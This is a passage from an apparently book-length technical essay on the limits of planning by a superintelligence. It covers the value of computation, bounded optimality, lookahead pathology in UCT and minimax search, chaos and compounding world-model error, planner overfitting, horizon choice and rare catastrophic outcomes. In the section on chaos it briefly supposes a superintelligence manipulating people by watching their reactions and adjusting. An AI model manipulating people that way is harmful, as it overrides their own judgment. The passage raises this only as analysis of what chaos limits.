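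The same researchers tested a rule based on the value of computation in a program that plays Go on a 9-by-9 board. The program estimated the value of each simulation to choose which to run at the first move of the tree, and used UCT for later moves in the tree. It stopped searching when it estimated that no simulation was worth the computing time, and saved the unused simulations for later turns in the game. When allotted 10,000 simulated games per move, it won 64% of its games against the ordinary UCT version. The advantage was greatest at intermediate allotments, because small ones leave few simulations to save and the saved simulations add little when the allotment is already very large.

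### Why the exact calculation leads to a regress

The formula above assumes that the planner stops after one more computation, but often a computation that is useless on its own makes the next one worthwhile. Suppose again that the moves are rated 10 and 9, and that the true worth of the second depends on two separate questions, each equally likely to add or subtract 0.9. One answer can raise the second move's rating only to 9.9, so the one-step value is zero, and a planner that looks one computation ahead never asks the first question. Two favourable answers raise the rating to 10.8, which is 0.8 better than the first move. This happens a quarter of the time, so the average gain is 0.2. If each question asked reduces the payoff by 0.05, and the planner asks the second only when the first answer is favourable, the average reduction is 0.075, which leaves a net gain of 0.125.

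The full value of a computation has to include the value of everything the planner might compute afterwards. Choosing computations is therefore a planning problem with its own tree, where the actions are the available computations and "stop", and the chance events are the computations' results. Tuisov writes out the Bellman recursion for this tree. At each point the planner compares the value of acting now with the value of the best further computation, and it should stop exactly when no computation's full value exceeds the value of the resources it uses. Tuisov writes that solving the recursion is "generally as difficult as solving the original search problem".

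Deciding when to stop searching also takes time, so the planner would have to decide how much time to spend on it, and then how much to spend on that decision. I. J. Good called the ideal "type II rationality", which means maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and effort of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a planner could seldom achieve this in full, because choosing the right computations is often harder than solving the original problem.

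Hay and colleagues prove that the average number of computations an optimal planner performs is at most the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation. The value of perfect information is what the planner would gain from learning the true worth of every option. If that gain is 1.25 and each computation reduces utility by 0.05, the planner performs at most 25 computations on average.

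A single decision can take far longer than average. Suppose a familiar option succeeds half the time, while a new one succeeds either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. The planner simulates the new option and tracks its successes minus its failures. If simulations are quick enough, the planner should continue whenever that difference is -1, 0 or 1. Starting from a tie, the next two simulations cancel out with probability 4/9, which returns the planner to a tie. This can repeat any number of times, so the planner may spend more time than the decision was worth. Continuing is still the right choice each time, because the planner cannot recover the time it has already spent.

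### Looking one computation ahead

The simplest way to avoid the regress is to use the one-step value and accept the errors. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a planner would run another computation under the one-step rule, it would also do so under the optimal rule, so a planner that follows the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late.

In tests with 25 options, the rule that looks only one simulation ahead often stopped far too early. Its results levelled off as the penalty for each simulation fell, because it soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. A "blinkered" rule, which allows for any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option, did much better. It would have found the pair of questions in the last example. When each option either succeeds or fails, and the planner has no prior information about how often,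 the time needed to work out the blinkered rule grows with the inverse square of the penalty, so a penalty ten times smaller makes the calculation take a hundred times longer.

Russell and Wefald (1989) had already called the single-step assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*. But their program for the board game Othello relied on it and soundly beat a standard search that rated positions the same way, while examining far fewer positions. So a crude estimate of what is worth computing can be much better than none. *Learning to Select Computations* (2018) describes a way to learn a better estimate. The true value of a computation lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information, and the algorithm learns to combine such quantities into a rule for selecting computations.

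### Satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon proposed a rule that needs even less calculation, called satisficing. The planner sets an aspiration level in advance and takes the first plan that reaches it. Russell and Subramanian note that the best level can be calculated for certain problems.

Suppose the planner can draw as many plans as it likes, each with a rating equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and loses 2 points for each plan it examines. If its best plan so far has rating $x$, examining another raises the best rating by $(100-x)^2/200$ on average. This equals the 2-point loss when $x$ is 80, so the planner should take the first plan rated 80 or more. On average it examines five plans, loses 10 points, and gets a plan rated 90.

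If examining each plan subtracted only 0.02 from the final value, the planner should stop at the first plan worth at least 98. It would examine 50 plans on average and lose a total of 1. A superintelligence whose computation uses few resources should therefore hold out for a better plan than a person would, but not for the best conceivable plan.

A planner can have difficulty deciding how good a plan must be before it stops searching, because it has to know how good the available plans tend to be. If it sets the level higher than any plan can reach, it never stops.

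### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian prefer to ask a different question. Instead of looking for the best computation at each moment, a designer looks for the best program that a given machine can run. An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program on the same machine would do better on average in the environments it faces:

$$l_{\text{opt}}=\arg\max_{l\in\mathcal L_M}V(l,M,\mathbf E)$$

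Here $\mathcal L_M$ is the set of programs that machine $M$ can run, and $V$ is the average utility that program $l$ achieves across the environments $\mathbf E$ when it runs on $M$. The program's running time affects $V$ because the environment keeps changing while the program runs. For example, a chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long loses every game on time.

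With a finite set of programs, some program always meets this standard. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with eight megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, which can hold about $2^{67{,}000{,}000}$ different programs. At least one of them plays tournament chess at least as well as all the others, but nobody knows which.

For simpler tasks they do construct optimal programs. One example is a machine that reads addresses and sorts letters into bins. It must deal with each letter before the next one arrives, or it jams. To illustrate the calculation, they suppose a program has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce decisions worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. It can run several in turn, and when time runs out it uses the best decision it has.

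With a known deadline of eight seconds, the program should run only the seven-second procedure. With six seconds, it should run the five-second one. But if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, it is a mistake to aim for the best available decision. The seven-second procedure has only a 30% chance of finishing in time, so running it alone is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. Running the two-second procedure and then the five-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. Running the five-second procedure alone is also worth 0.25.

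This approach ends the regress because the finished program never has to decide how long to deliberate about its own deliberation. The designer settles that once, in advance, and the work benefits every letter the machine sorts. But the designer's own search is also limited, and for anything as complicated as chess it will not find the optimal program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a weaker standard, modelled on how complexity theory compares algorithms. A superintelligence that wrote its own planning software would be in the designer's position, and a long search could be worthwhile if it expected to use the result often.

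### When more search makes the choice worse

All these rules assume that a computation helps, or at worst wastes time. Tuisov proves that the one-step value of a computation, not counting the time it takes, is never negative, because the planner can always ignore the result. The proof requires the planner to update its probabilities correctly. Search programs use shortcuts, such as treating the ratings of distant positions as exact or averaging over all the positions they visit. With these shortcuts, extra search can lead to worse decisions.

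Researchers call it lookahead pathology when searching deeper leads to worse moves. D. F. Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl analysed it in the early 1980s in artificial two-player games where the players take turns splitting a board. They used minimax search, which applies backward induction to estimated ratings and assumes that each player picks the move with the best rating for that player.

Searching deeper can increase a program's error rate. Suppose a program misjudges each position 10% of the time, independently of the others, and a player has two moves, both of which lose. Searching one move deeper gives the correct result only if the program judges both resulting positions correctly, which happens 81% of the time, so the error rate rises from 10% to 19%. If both moves win, the error rate falls to 1%. Whether searching deeper helps overall depends on how often each kind of position occurs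 and whether mistakes about neighbouring positions are independent.

#### Nguyen and Ramanujan's experiment

The early results concerned minimax. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, asked whether UCT has the same problem. They generated games in which every position is a win for one player or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If that player is winning, one move always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the critical rate. Every winning position has exactly one winning move when the critical rate is 1, and every move keeps the win when it is 0.

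For their main experiment, Nguyen and Ramanujan used games 50 moves deep, with 500 games for each combination of settings. They varied the number of moves per position and how strongly UCT favours moves it has rarely tried. UCT received a rating for each position it evaluated, not the true winner. They drew these ratings at random from the scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to winning or losing positions, so the ratings were about as informative as real ones. They then compared how often UCT found a correct first move at budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations.

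Larger budgets made UCT's choices worse in every setting at a critical rate of 1. They also did so in games 200 and 2,000 moves deep, and with ratings taken from an Othello program. At 0.9, the decline was clearest when there were many moves per position and UCT spread its search widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

UCT fails on the chain of decisions from the previous section because the best ending lies behind steps that look bad. These games have no such trap. The same rule applies to both players, and each has an enormous number of winning endings. UCT also makes fairly good choices in these games at first and then gets worse, whereas in the chain it does badly from the start.

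#### How averaging hides the right move

Consider a game with two moves per position, a critical rate of 1 and a planner that is winning. One move keeps the win and the other loses it. From Nguyen and Ramanujan's equations one can work out what share of the positions further down are winning for the planner:

| Moves further down | After the right move | After the wrong move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
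| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 points |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 points |
| 10 | 33.4% | 33.3% | 0.1 points |

The percentages go up and down because the player to move has an advantage. The difference halves with every level, since whichever player is winning has many ways to blunder.

UCT rates a move by averaging the results from all the positions it has searched below that move. With a small budget, it has searched only near the top of the tree, where the two moves are easy to tell apart. If it then explores evenly, more than half the positions it has visited are in the deepest layer, where the two moves look almost the same. Including these positions in the average obscures the clear difference found near the top.

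This can happen even if every rating is perfect. A planner with perfect ratings needs to look only one move ahead, and averaging over a deep tree instead loses the information in those ratings. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that at a critical rate of 1, the performance of UCT with perfect ratings declines towards that of guessing if its exploration constant is large enough to force an even search. Their proof needs a constant of about 230,000 for 10,000 iterations, compared with about 1.4 in the classic rule. In the experiments, the decline began at much lower values, but with perfect ratings it still appeared only under heavy exploration.

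With less exploration, UCT keeps returning to the best replies, so its averages move towards the true result. In games like these, a larger exploration bonus can cause the decline, which complicates the case for the larger bonus that Coquelin and Munos proposed.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also tested alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that can't affect the result. It never averages, but it also got worse with depth, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above, so averaging isn't the only cause. The cause here is presumably the older one, errors in the ratings that grow on the way back up the tree.

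#### Why chess mostly escapes

Chess programs have become stronger largely by searching deeper, so something must protect them from pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions. In 2010, Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together and found that pathology is worst when there are many moves per position, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values, and when the rating method distinguishes only a few levels. Chess has many moves per position, but its neighbouring positions usually have similar values, and chess programs rate positions on a fine scale. A player who is a rook ahead now will probably still be a rook ahead in four moves, so a deep search gathers more evidence about the same advantage. Nau and colleagues did find pathology in some parts of chess and in some versions of the board game kalah.

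Chess positions often have a high critical rate. Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated the rate for large samples of positions, using deep Stockfish searches to judge who was winning, and found that it was above 0.9 in 40–50% of them. In most positions later in the game, either nearly all the alternative moves were harmless or nearly all were fatal. Their synthetic games keep the rate constant throughout, and the ratings don't become more reliable as the game nears its end. They leave open whether UCT declines in any real domain.

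They advise anyone who uses UCT to plot its performance against its search budget before relying on it. This is easy for a game, where the program can play thousands of test matches. A planner that faces a decision for the first time has no such record and would have to judge from similar problems whether more search is likely to help.

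## How prediction errors grow with the length of a plan

In the games of the last section, the program could always compute which position would follow each move. Outside games, a planner has to predict what its actions lead to. Each prediction starts from the one before it, so an early error carries through the rest of the plan. A more intelligent planner could reduce the errors that come from a poor world model, but others would remain even if it knew every law of nature.

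### Pinball and the limits of measurement

Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even an unlimited intelligence couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead. A system is chaotic if small uncertainties about its state grow exponentially with time. Weather is the classic example. They write that after about ten days, forecasts from large simulations are worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place.

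The research group AI Impacts works out the limit on prediction for a simplified pinball table. The ball moves without friction among three round disks, each with a radius $R$ of 2 cm and at least $L=5$ cm from the others. Suppose two possible paths of the ball run parallel, a distance $\delta$ apart, towards the same disk. Because the disk is curved, they strike its surface at angles that differ by at least $\delta/R$. Reflection doubles the difference, so when the paths reach the next disk, they are at least $2L\delta/R=5\delta$ apart.

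Every bounce therefore multiplies the uncertainty by at least five, and 12 bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, becomes at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a path predicted to hit the centre of a disk can miss it entirely.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. If the uncertainty starts at $\delta_0$, grows by a factor $k$ at every step, and makes the prediction useless once it reaches $\Delta$, the prediction lasts for

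$$N=\frac{\ln(\Delta/\delta_0)}{\ln k}$$

steps. For the pinball table, with $\Delta$ equal to the radius of a disk, this gives:

| Initial uncertainty | Bounces the planner can predict |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3.3 |
| 0.1 micrometres | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Every extra bounce requires five times as much precision, so each row, which is a thousand times more precise than the one above it, adds $\ln 1000/\ln 5$, or about 4.3 bounces. Exhaustive search had a similar problem, since every extra step required a hundred times as much computation.

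AI Impacts cites Heisenberg's uncertainty principle to argue that nobody could place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. The principle alone is less strict for such a heavy object. By a rough calculation, it would let an 80-gram steel ball moving at one metre per second be located to within about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which would be enough to predict 22 bounces. In practice, the atoms in the ball and disks vibrate by far more than this, so an atom's width is a generous limit for any real table. Ten million times more precision adds only ten bounces, so the exact limit makes little difference.

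### Planning around chaos

An expected-value planner can work from the probability of each outcome without knowing which one will happen. Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often stay predictable. A city can use rainfall records to decide how large its drains should be, even though it can't know whether it will rain on a given day next spring. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also change unpredictably, which leaves the planner without reliable probabilities.

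Chaos mainly limits how much the planner can achieve by choosing carefully at the start. After 15 bounces, the ball could be almost anywhere between the disks, however the planner launched it. All launches then have nearly the same expected value, so thinking longer about which one to choose would help little.

Good pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table. According to AI Impacts, they catch it with the flippers and aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball. Critics of the argument from chaos think a superintelligence would do the same on a larger scale. It could look for plans that work whatever the chaotic system does, much as people build roofs without knowing when it will rain.

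The planner could also correct the ball's course. If it could see the ball to within 0.1 mm at every bounce and nudge it, it would need to predict only one bounce ahead, with an uncertainty of about 0.5 mm. The table's sensitivity would help, because a nudge of 0.1 mm moves the ball by about 6 cm four bounces later. But the planner would have to keep watching and nudging, because without these corrections the uncertainty would grow fivefold per bounce again.

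Heninger and Johnson consider it likely, but not proven, that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which could make people harder to manipulate. But a manipulator who can watch people's reactions and adjust would need less foresight than one who has to get everything right in advance. Critics add that people travelled to the moon despite facing the same chaos. Chaos rules out plans that depend on the details of a chaotic system far in the future, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would plan only slightly better than people do.

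### How errors in a world model build up

A planner that learns its world model from data also makes errors in systems that aren't chaotic. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two states, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz constant. If the prediction is off by $e_k$ after $k$ steps, the next step stretches that error by at most $L$ and adds at most $\varepsilon$:

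$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad e_k\le\varepsilon\,\frac{L^k-1}{L-1}$$

if the planner starts with the exact state. (For $L=1$, the bound is simply $k\varepsilon$.) On the pinball table, $L$ is at least 5. In a room with a thermostat it is below 1, because a room that starts one degree too warm is less than one degree too warm an hour later.

The planner cares about the value of the whole plan, so it has to add up the errors in the rewards. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and each reward is off by as much as the state is. The largest possible errors are then:

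| $L$ | State, after 10 steps | After 20 | After 40 | Plan's value, over 10 steps | Over 20 | Over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 1.21 | 3.11 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 2.10 | 8.20 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 1.87 | 73.4 | 1.06 | 10.2 | 439 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the state error levels off, so the error in the plan's value eventually grows linearly with the plan's length. When $L$ is 1, errors persist without growing, and the error in the value grows quadratically. When $L$ is above 1, each step enlarges old errors, and the error in the value can grow exponentially.

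Discounting keeps the total error under a fixed limit if $\gamma L$ is below 1, because later errors then lose weight faster than they grow. For $L=1.2$, the discount factor must be below 0.83, so a reward ten steps away keeps less than about 16% of its weight.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) extends these bounds to models that predict a network, such as a set of companies and the supply contracts between them. Such a model can make errors about both the companies and the contracts, and each kind of error adds to the other. Suppose each kind would shrink by 10% per step on its own, but also adds 20% of its size to the other kind. The total error then grows by 10% per step instead of fading, which can ruin a long forecast.

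All of these are worst cases, and in Song and Cai's experiments the estimated amplification factor was a poor guide to whether errors would explode. For a network in which every node connects to every other, they estimated a factor of about 225 per step, which would allow errors to grow by a factor of 10⁷⁵ over 32 steps. Yet this network had the smallest median error after 32 steps of the seven kinds they tested. On a network dominated by a few hubs, predictions diverged in all three runs, although the estimated factor was only 24.

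### The simulation lemma

When outcomes are uncertain, a better measure of a model's error is how much probability it puts in the wrong place. Suppose the model misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability at each step. After $k$ steps, the imagined run and the real one have separated with a probability of at most $k\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, each step after the separation can change the total by at most $R_{\max}$. Over $H$ steps this adds up to

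$$|V_{\text{model}}-V_{\text{true}}|\le R_{\max}\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}k\varepsilon=\varepsilon R_{\max}\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

This is a simple form of the simulation lemma. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and rewards are at most 1, the value is off by at most 0.45 over ten steps, 1.9 over twenty and 7.8 over forty. The error grows at most quadratically, not exponentially, because a run that departs from the prediction can lose at most its remaining reward.

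Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for a planner that estimates its probabilities by counting. If it has observed every action in every state $n$ times, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the model's value for every policy in a set $\Pi$ is correct to within

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

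Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ represents the plan's length. It is 10 when the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore makes the bound 100 times larger, and the planner needs 10,000 times as many observations to bring the bound back to its earlier value.

The simulation lemma works well for a model that is usually right and occasionally very wrong. It gives no useful bound for a model of the pinball table that always puts the ball an atom's width from its true position, because that model never predicts exactly the right state and so puts all of the probability on wrong states. The Lipschitz bound works well for that model, at least for the first few bounces.

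### How a planner finds the errors in its model

These bounds cover every plan equally, but a planner doesn't choose its plans at random. Suppose a courier's map is right about 99 bridges and shows one more that has collapsed. Someone who picked routes at random would seldom try to cross it. The courier's planner picks it whenever the crossing would save time, and the more routes it compares, the more likely it is to find one that uses the missing bridge. Arumugam and colleagues call this planner overfitting, in which the planner optimises its behaviour to exploit errors in the model. (The optimizer's curse is the same selection effect for errors in the ratings themselves.)

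The model is also likely to be least accurate about the situations the planner most prefers. It was trained on records of past behaviour, and an exceptionally good plan usually involves doing something that nobody did in those records. The planner therefore relies on guesses in situations where the data could not have corrected an overly favourable prediction.

If the model rates every plan to within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the chosen plan is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. With an error of up to 1, for example, the planner might choose a plan rated 10 that is worth 9 over a plan rated 9.9 that is worth 10.9. But the guarantee requires this accuracy for every plan the planner compares, including strange ones.

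The planner can limit its loss from prediction errors by considering fewer plans. Arumugam and colleagues prove that this loss is at most the gap in value between the best plan overall and the best one it considers, plus twice the model's largest error about any plan it considers. Considering more plans can only narrow that gap and raise the largest error.

### The best horizon for an inaccurate model

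A shorter horizon is one way to permit fewer plans. In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues showed that a planner with a learned model can do better if it plans with a lower discount factor than the one that measures its success. Suppose success counts at $\gamma$ and the planner uses $\check\gamma$. Let $\ell=1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\check\ell=1/(1-\check\gamma)$ be the plan lengths that correspond to these discounts. The planner's loss is then at most

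$$R_{\max}\,(\ell-\check\ell)+2R_{\max}\,\check\ell^{\,2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2|S||A||\Pi_{\check\gamma}|/\delta\big)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Pi_{\check\gamma}$ is the set of policies that could be optimal at the lower discount. The first term is the price of ignoring the distant future, and the second is the price of trusting the model. A lower $\check\gamma$ increases the first and reduces the second, partly because fewer policies can be optimal for a short-sighted planner.

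Arumugam and colleagues repeated one of Jiang's experiments on random problems with ten states and two actions. They built each model from 5 to 50 short runs of random behaviour, using 1,000 datasets for each number of runs. An intermediate discount gave the best results, and the best discount rose as the planner got more data.

The theorem gives much weaker support for this pattern. In the worst case, a planner that uses a discount factor of 0.9 when success is measured at 0.99 could lose 90 out of a possible 100 just by giving the future too little weight. Arumugam and colleagues found that the bound on loss is lowest at an intermediate discount factor only between about 50,000 and 900,000 samples. With fewer samples, it is lowest when the planner ignores the future completely, although in the experiments some foresight already helped with far less data.

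They got almost the same results from a planner that assumed random actions would sometimes replace the ones it chose. This works for a similar reason. A planner that expects some of its actions to be replaced gives a low rating to a plan that succeeds only if the model is right in every detail.

The best planning horizon depends on the quality of the model. Suppose a planner that looks $H$ steps ahead loses $20\times0.7^H$ in value by ignoring what comes later and $0.02H^2$ through errors in its model. Its best horizon is 9 steps. If the loss from model errors were only a tenth as large, the best horizon would be 14 steps. A superintelligence with a far better model should look further ahead than people do, but in this example a tenfold cut in the loss from errors lengthens the best horizon by only about half.

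#### A horizon test with simulated robots

*HaM-World* (2026) reports a direct test. Its planner controls simulated robots through a learned world model. At each step it samples sequences of actions, refines the ones that the model rates highest, carries out the first action, and plans again. The researchers trained the system with a horizon of six steps and then changed only the horizon:

| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best horizon and score | Score at 20 steps | Change from 6 to 20 |
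|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 12 steps, 63.6 | 61.7 | +4.8% |
| Running | 184.4 | 14 steps, 196.2 | 168.1 | −8.8% |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 6 steps, 254.0 | 36.0 | −85.8% |
| Reaching a target | 150.6 | 6 steps, 150.6 | 126.0 | −16.3% |

The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, three of the four scores were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at six steps, and planning took more than three times as long.

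Errors in the model probably don't explain the whole decline. The planner sampled the same number of action sequences at every horizon, so it covered the possible 20-step sequences much more thinly than the six-step ones. This less thorough search may also have contributed.

The score on the finger task also fell by more than four-fifths without exponential growth in error. The squared prediction error rose from 0.72 after three steps to 11.55 after twenty, so the error itself grew about fourfold while the horizon grew nearly sevenfold, which is slower than linear growth.

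The same tests show that the better of two models can depend on the horizon. After three steps, this model had a much smaller error than TD-MPC2, an established rival, on all four tasks. After twenty steps it had a larger error on all four. (The comparison is rough, because each model describes states in its own internal numbers.)

### What replanning repairs

Replanning means taking one step, observing the result and planning again from there. It stops errors about the current state from building up. With $L=1.2$ and an error of 0.01 per step, a planner that carries out a 20-step plan without observing the results can end up 1.87 away from where it expected to be. If it observes the result of every step, it can start each new plan from the observed state. Its forecast for 20 steps ahead can still be off by 1.87, but this error does harm only if it changes the next action.

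This is why a driver can cross a continent with a poor forecast of the traffic, and why planners with short horizons often do well, since they only have to get the next action right each time. But the planner in the horizon test replanned after every step and still did badly at 20 steps on the finger task, so replanning doesn't help if the planner keeps choosing the wrong next action because its long forecast is distorted.

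Replanning also can't undo an irreversible step. Suppose one forecast in ten is wrong and leads to a mistaken action. If the planner can reverse each mistake at a loss of 2 units of value, it loses an average of 0.2 units per decision. If the action is irreversible and a mistake loses 100 units, the average loss is 10 units per decision, however quickly the planner notices.

A less obvious version of this occurs in the oil problem. A planner that compares only fixed plans leases the land, which leaves it nothing to replan, even if it intended to replan after seeing the rock.

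Feedback also has to arrive in time. *HaM-World* also tested the system with each action delayed by two steps, without retraining it, and the score on the finger task fell from 254 to 74. Similarly, if a policy's side effects take ten years to appear, a government that reviews the policy every year will renew it nine times before it sees them.

A new observation also does not correct the world model by itself. When the courier reaches the missing bridge and turns back, its planner has the courier's exact location. But unless the planner also updates the map, it may plan to cross the same bridge again.

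### Why accurate models can plan badly

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error. Two studies from 2026 found that the model with the smallest average error does not always make the best plans, because some errors do more harm than others.

Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, reproduced a small world model that moves a point between two rooms through a door, and compared three trained versions whose one-step errors differed by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions were better at reaching nearby goals. But when the goal was 100 frames away, the least accurate version was the best planner by a wide margin, and the two most accurate ones finished farther from the goal than random actions did. Success rates for these distant goals ranged from 14% to 80% when the planner had 150 steps.

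This evidence is limited because it covers only three versions and one simple task, and each figure comes from a single training seed. Singh gives a good reason for caution by reporting that another of the study's findings changed from an advantage of 39 percentage points in one trained version to a disadvantage of 6 points in another.

*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) reports a more controlled test. In its grid world, an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe the state. Six matter to the task, such as the agent's position and whether it has the key, and the other six describe distractions. The researchers added varying amounts of noise to a perfect model, sometimes to the numbers that matter and sometimes to the distractions, and gave every model the same planner.

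Two of these models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. The one with noise only in the distractions reached the goal 97% of the time, as often as the perfect model. The one with most of its noise in the numbers that matter reached it 37% of the time. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with decision-relevant error, which counts only the numbers that matter. A correlation of −1 would mean that more error always went with less success.

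Which errors matter depends on the task. In a second version of the game, a number that had been a distraction determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a fatal hazard. A model with noise in that number succeeded 97% of the time in the original game but 82% of the time in the second. A model with similar noise in another distraction succeeded 97% of the time in both.

Small errors about relevant facts were harmless as long as the predicted agent stayed in the correct square. Larger errors did more damage the deeper the planner searched, because noise built up at each imagined step and the planner looked up the value of the wrong square.

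The strong correlation is partly a result of the design. The planner read only the six relevant numbers, so noise in the others couldn't affect it. The researchers also knew in advance which numbers mattered, and their attempt to estimate this from data failed. Among the seven models that learned from data instead of receiving artificial noise, neither measure reliably ranked the planners. The model with the lowest error by both measures succeeded only 4% of the time. It had learned to ignore the distractions completely, and its imagined runs drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

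Accuracy still helps when it improves the comparison between plans. *HaM-World* tested its model against TD-MPC2 in 600 situations, with both scoring the same 64 sequences of actions. The HaM-World model had smaller reward errors and picked the actual best sequence 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2. A planner only needs to rank plans correctly, so an error that raises every score equally does no harm.

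A model with small average errors can also make a single error that ruins every plan. Wang and colleagues trained one of their models only on random behaviour, in which the agent hardly ever picked up the key. The model's average errors were small, but it never learned that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. The door therefore stayed shut in every future it predicted, and the goal was out of reach. Although the planner observed the true state and replanned after every step, the agent wandered around the first room until time ran out in every trial.

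## Rare, extreme and unforeseen futures

A planner with a perfect world model can still overlook a disaster if it judges its plans by random samples of their outcomes. Suppose one plan's utility is 50 higher than its rival's, except that one time in a million it causes an accident with a utility of −10⁸. The accident lowers the plan's expected utility by 10⁻⁶ × 10⁸ = 100, so the planner should choose the rival. But if it simulates the plan 10,000 times, there is a 99% chance that no run contains the accident, in which case the planner chooses the dangerous plan.

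If the accident does turn up once in the 10,000 runs, the planner puts the loss at 10,000, a hundred times too high. The estimate is right on average but almost never close. The sample also gives no hint that anything is missing. Planners usually judge their margin of error by how much the sampled results vary, and runs without the accident don't show the variation it causes. To estimate the loss with a standard error of 10, the planner would need about 100 million runs. (Sparse sampling's guarantee covers such cases only because the number of samples it requires grows with the square of the largest possible total.)

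### Sampling disasters on purpose

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing the important futures more often than they would really occur, and then giving each one less weight to compensate. If $P(x)$ is the true probability of a future $x$ and $Q(x)$ is the probability with which the planner draws it, the estimate from $n$ runs is

$$\widehat{EU}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,U(x_i)$$

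Suppose the planner makes the accident happen in half its runs. Each accident then has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or two in a million, and contributes −200. The other runs contribute nothing to the loss from accidents, so the average is still −100. A hundred runs now give a standard error of 10, which took 100 million runs before.

The planner doesn't need this method in that example, because it knows the accident's probability and utility and can multiply them. The method is more useful when the planner knows how often each component fails but not which combinations of failures are dangerous. Suppose the accident happens when three pumps fail together, and each fails independently one time in a hundred. The planner can raise each failure rate to one half in its simulator. The accident then happens in one run in eight, and about 700 runs give the same standard error of 10.

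The planner still needs a simulator that lets it change the failure rates, and it needs the true rates to work out the weights. If it hasn't accounted for a flood that happens once in 10,000 years' worth of runs and would stop all three pumps at once, the accident is about a hundred times more likely than it thinks, and its estimate of the loss is too low by the same factor. More runs would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of future that the planner never draws.

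### The St Petersburg game

The accident's expected loss is at least a definite number. In the St Petersburg game, an eighteenth-century puzzle, the average has no finite value. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2^n$ units of utility if the first heads comes on flip $n$. The chance of that is $1/2^n$, so every possible length of game adds exactly 1 to the expected utility:

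$$\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac14\cdot4+\tfrac18\cdot8+\dots=1+1+1+\dots$$

Half of all games pay only 2, and fewer than one in a thousand pay more than 1,024. A planner that simulated the game would typically find an average payoff of roughly 10 after a thousand runs and 20 after a million, and the average would keep rising slowly as it ran more.

When the prizes are money, one answer is that money above some amount adds no value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* considers a cap of about $17 million, which makes the game worth a little over $25. The first 24 prizes each add a dollar to the expected value, and all the rarer ones together add about one more. But few people think that a dollar above $17 million is worth nothing. And if utility rises without limit, however slowly, someone can rebuild the game with prizes large enough that each has twice the utility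 of the last.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) shows that no outcome is worth exactly as much as the game, not even an infinitely good one. The game is better than any finite prize, because a version that stops after $n$ flips is already worth $n$. But the game always pays a finite prize, so any outcome better than every finite prize is also better than the game. The planner therefore can't replace that branch of its tree with a single number.

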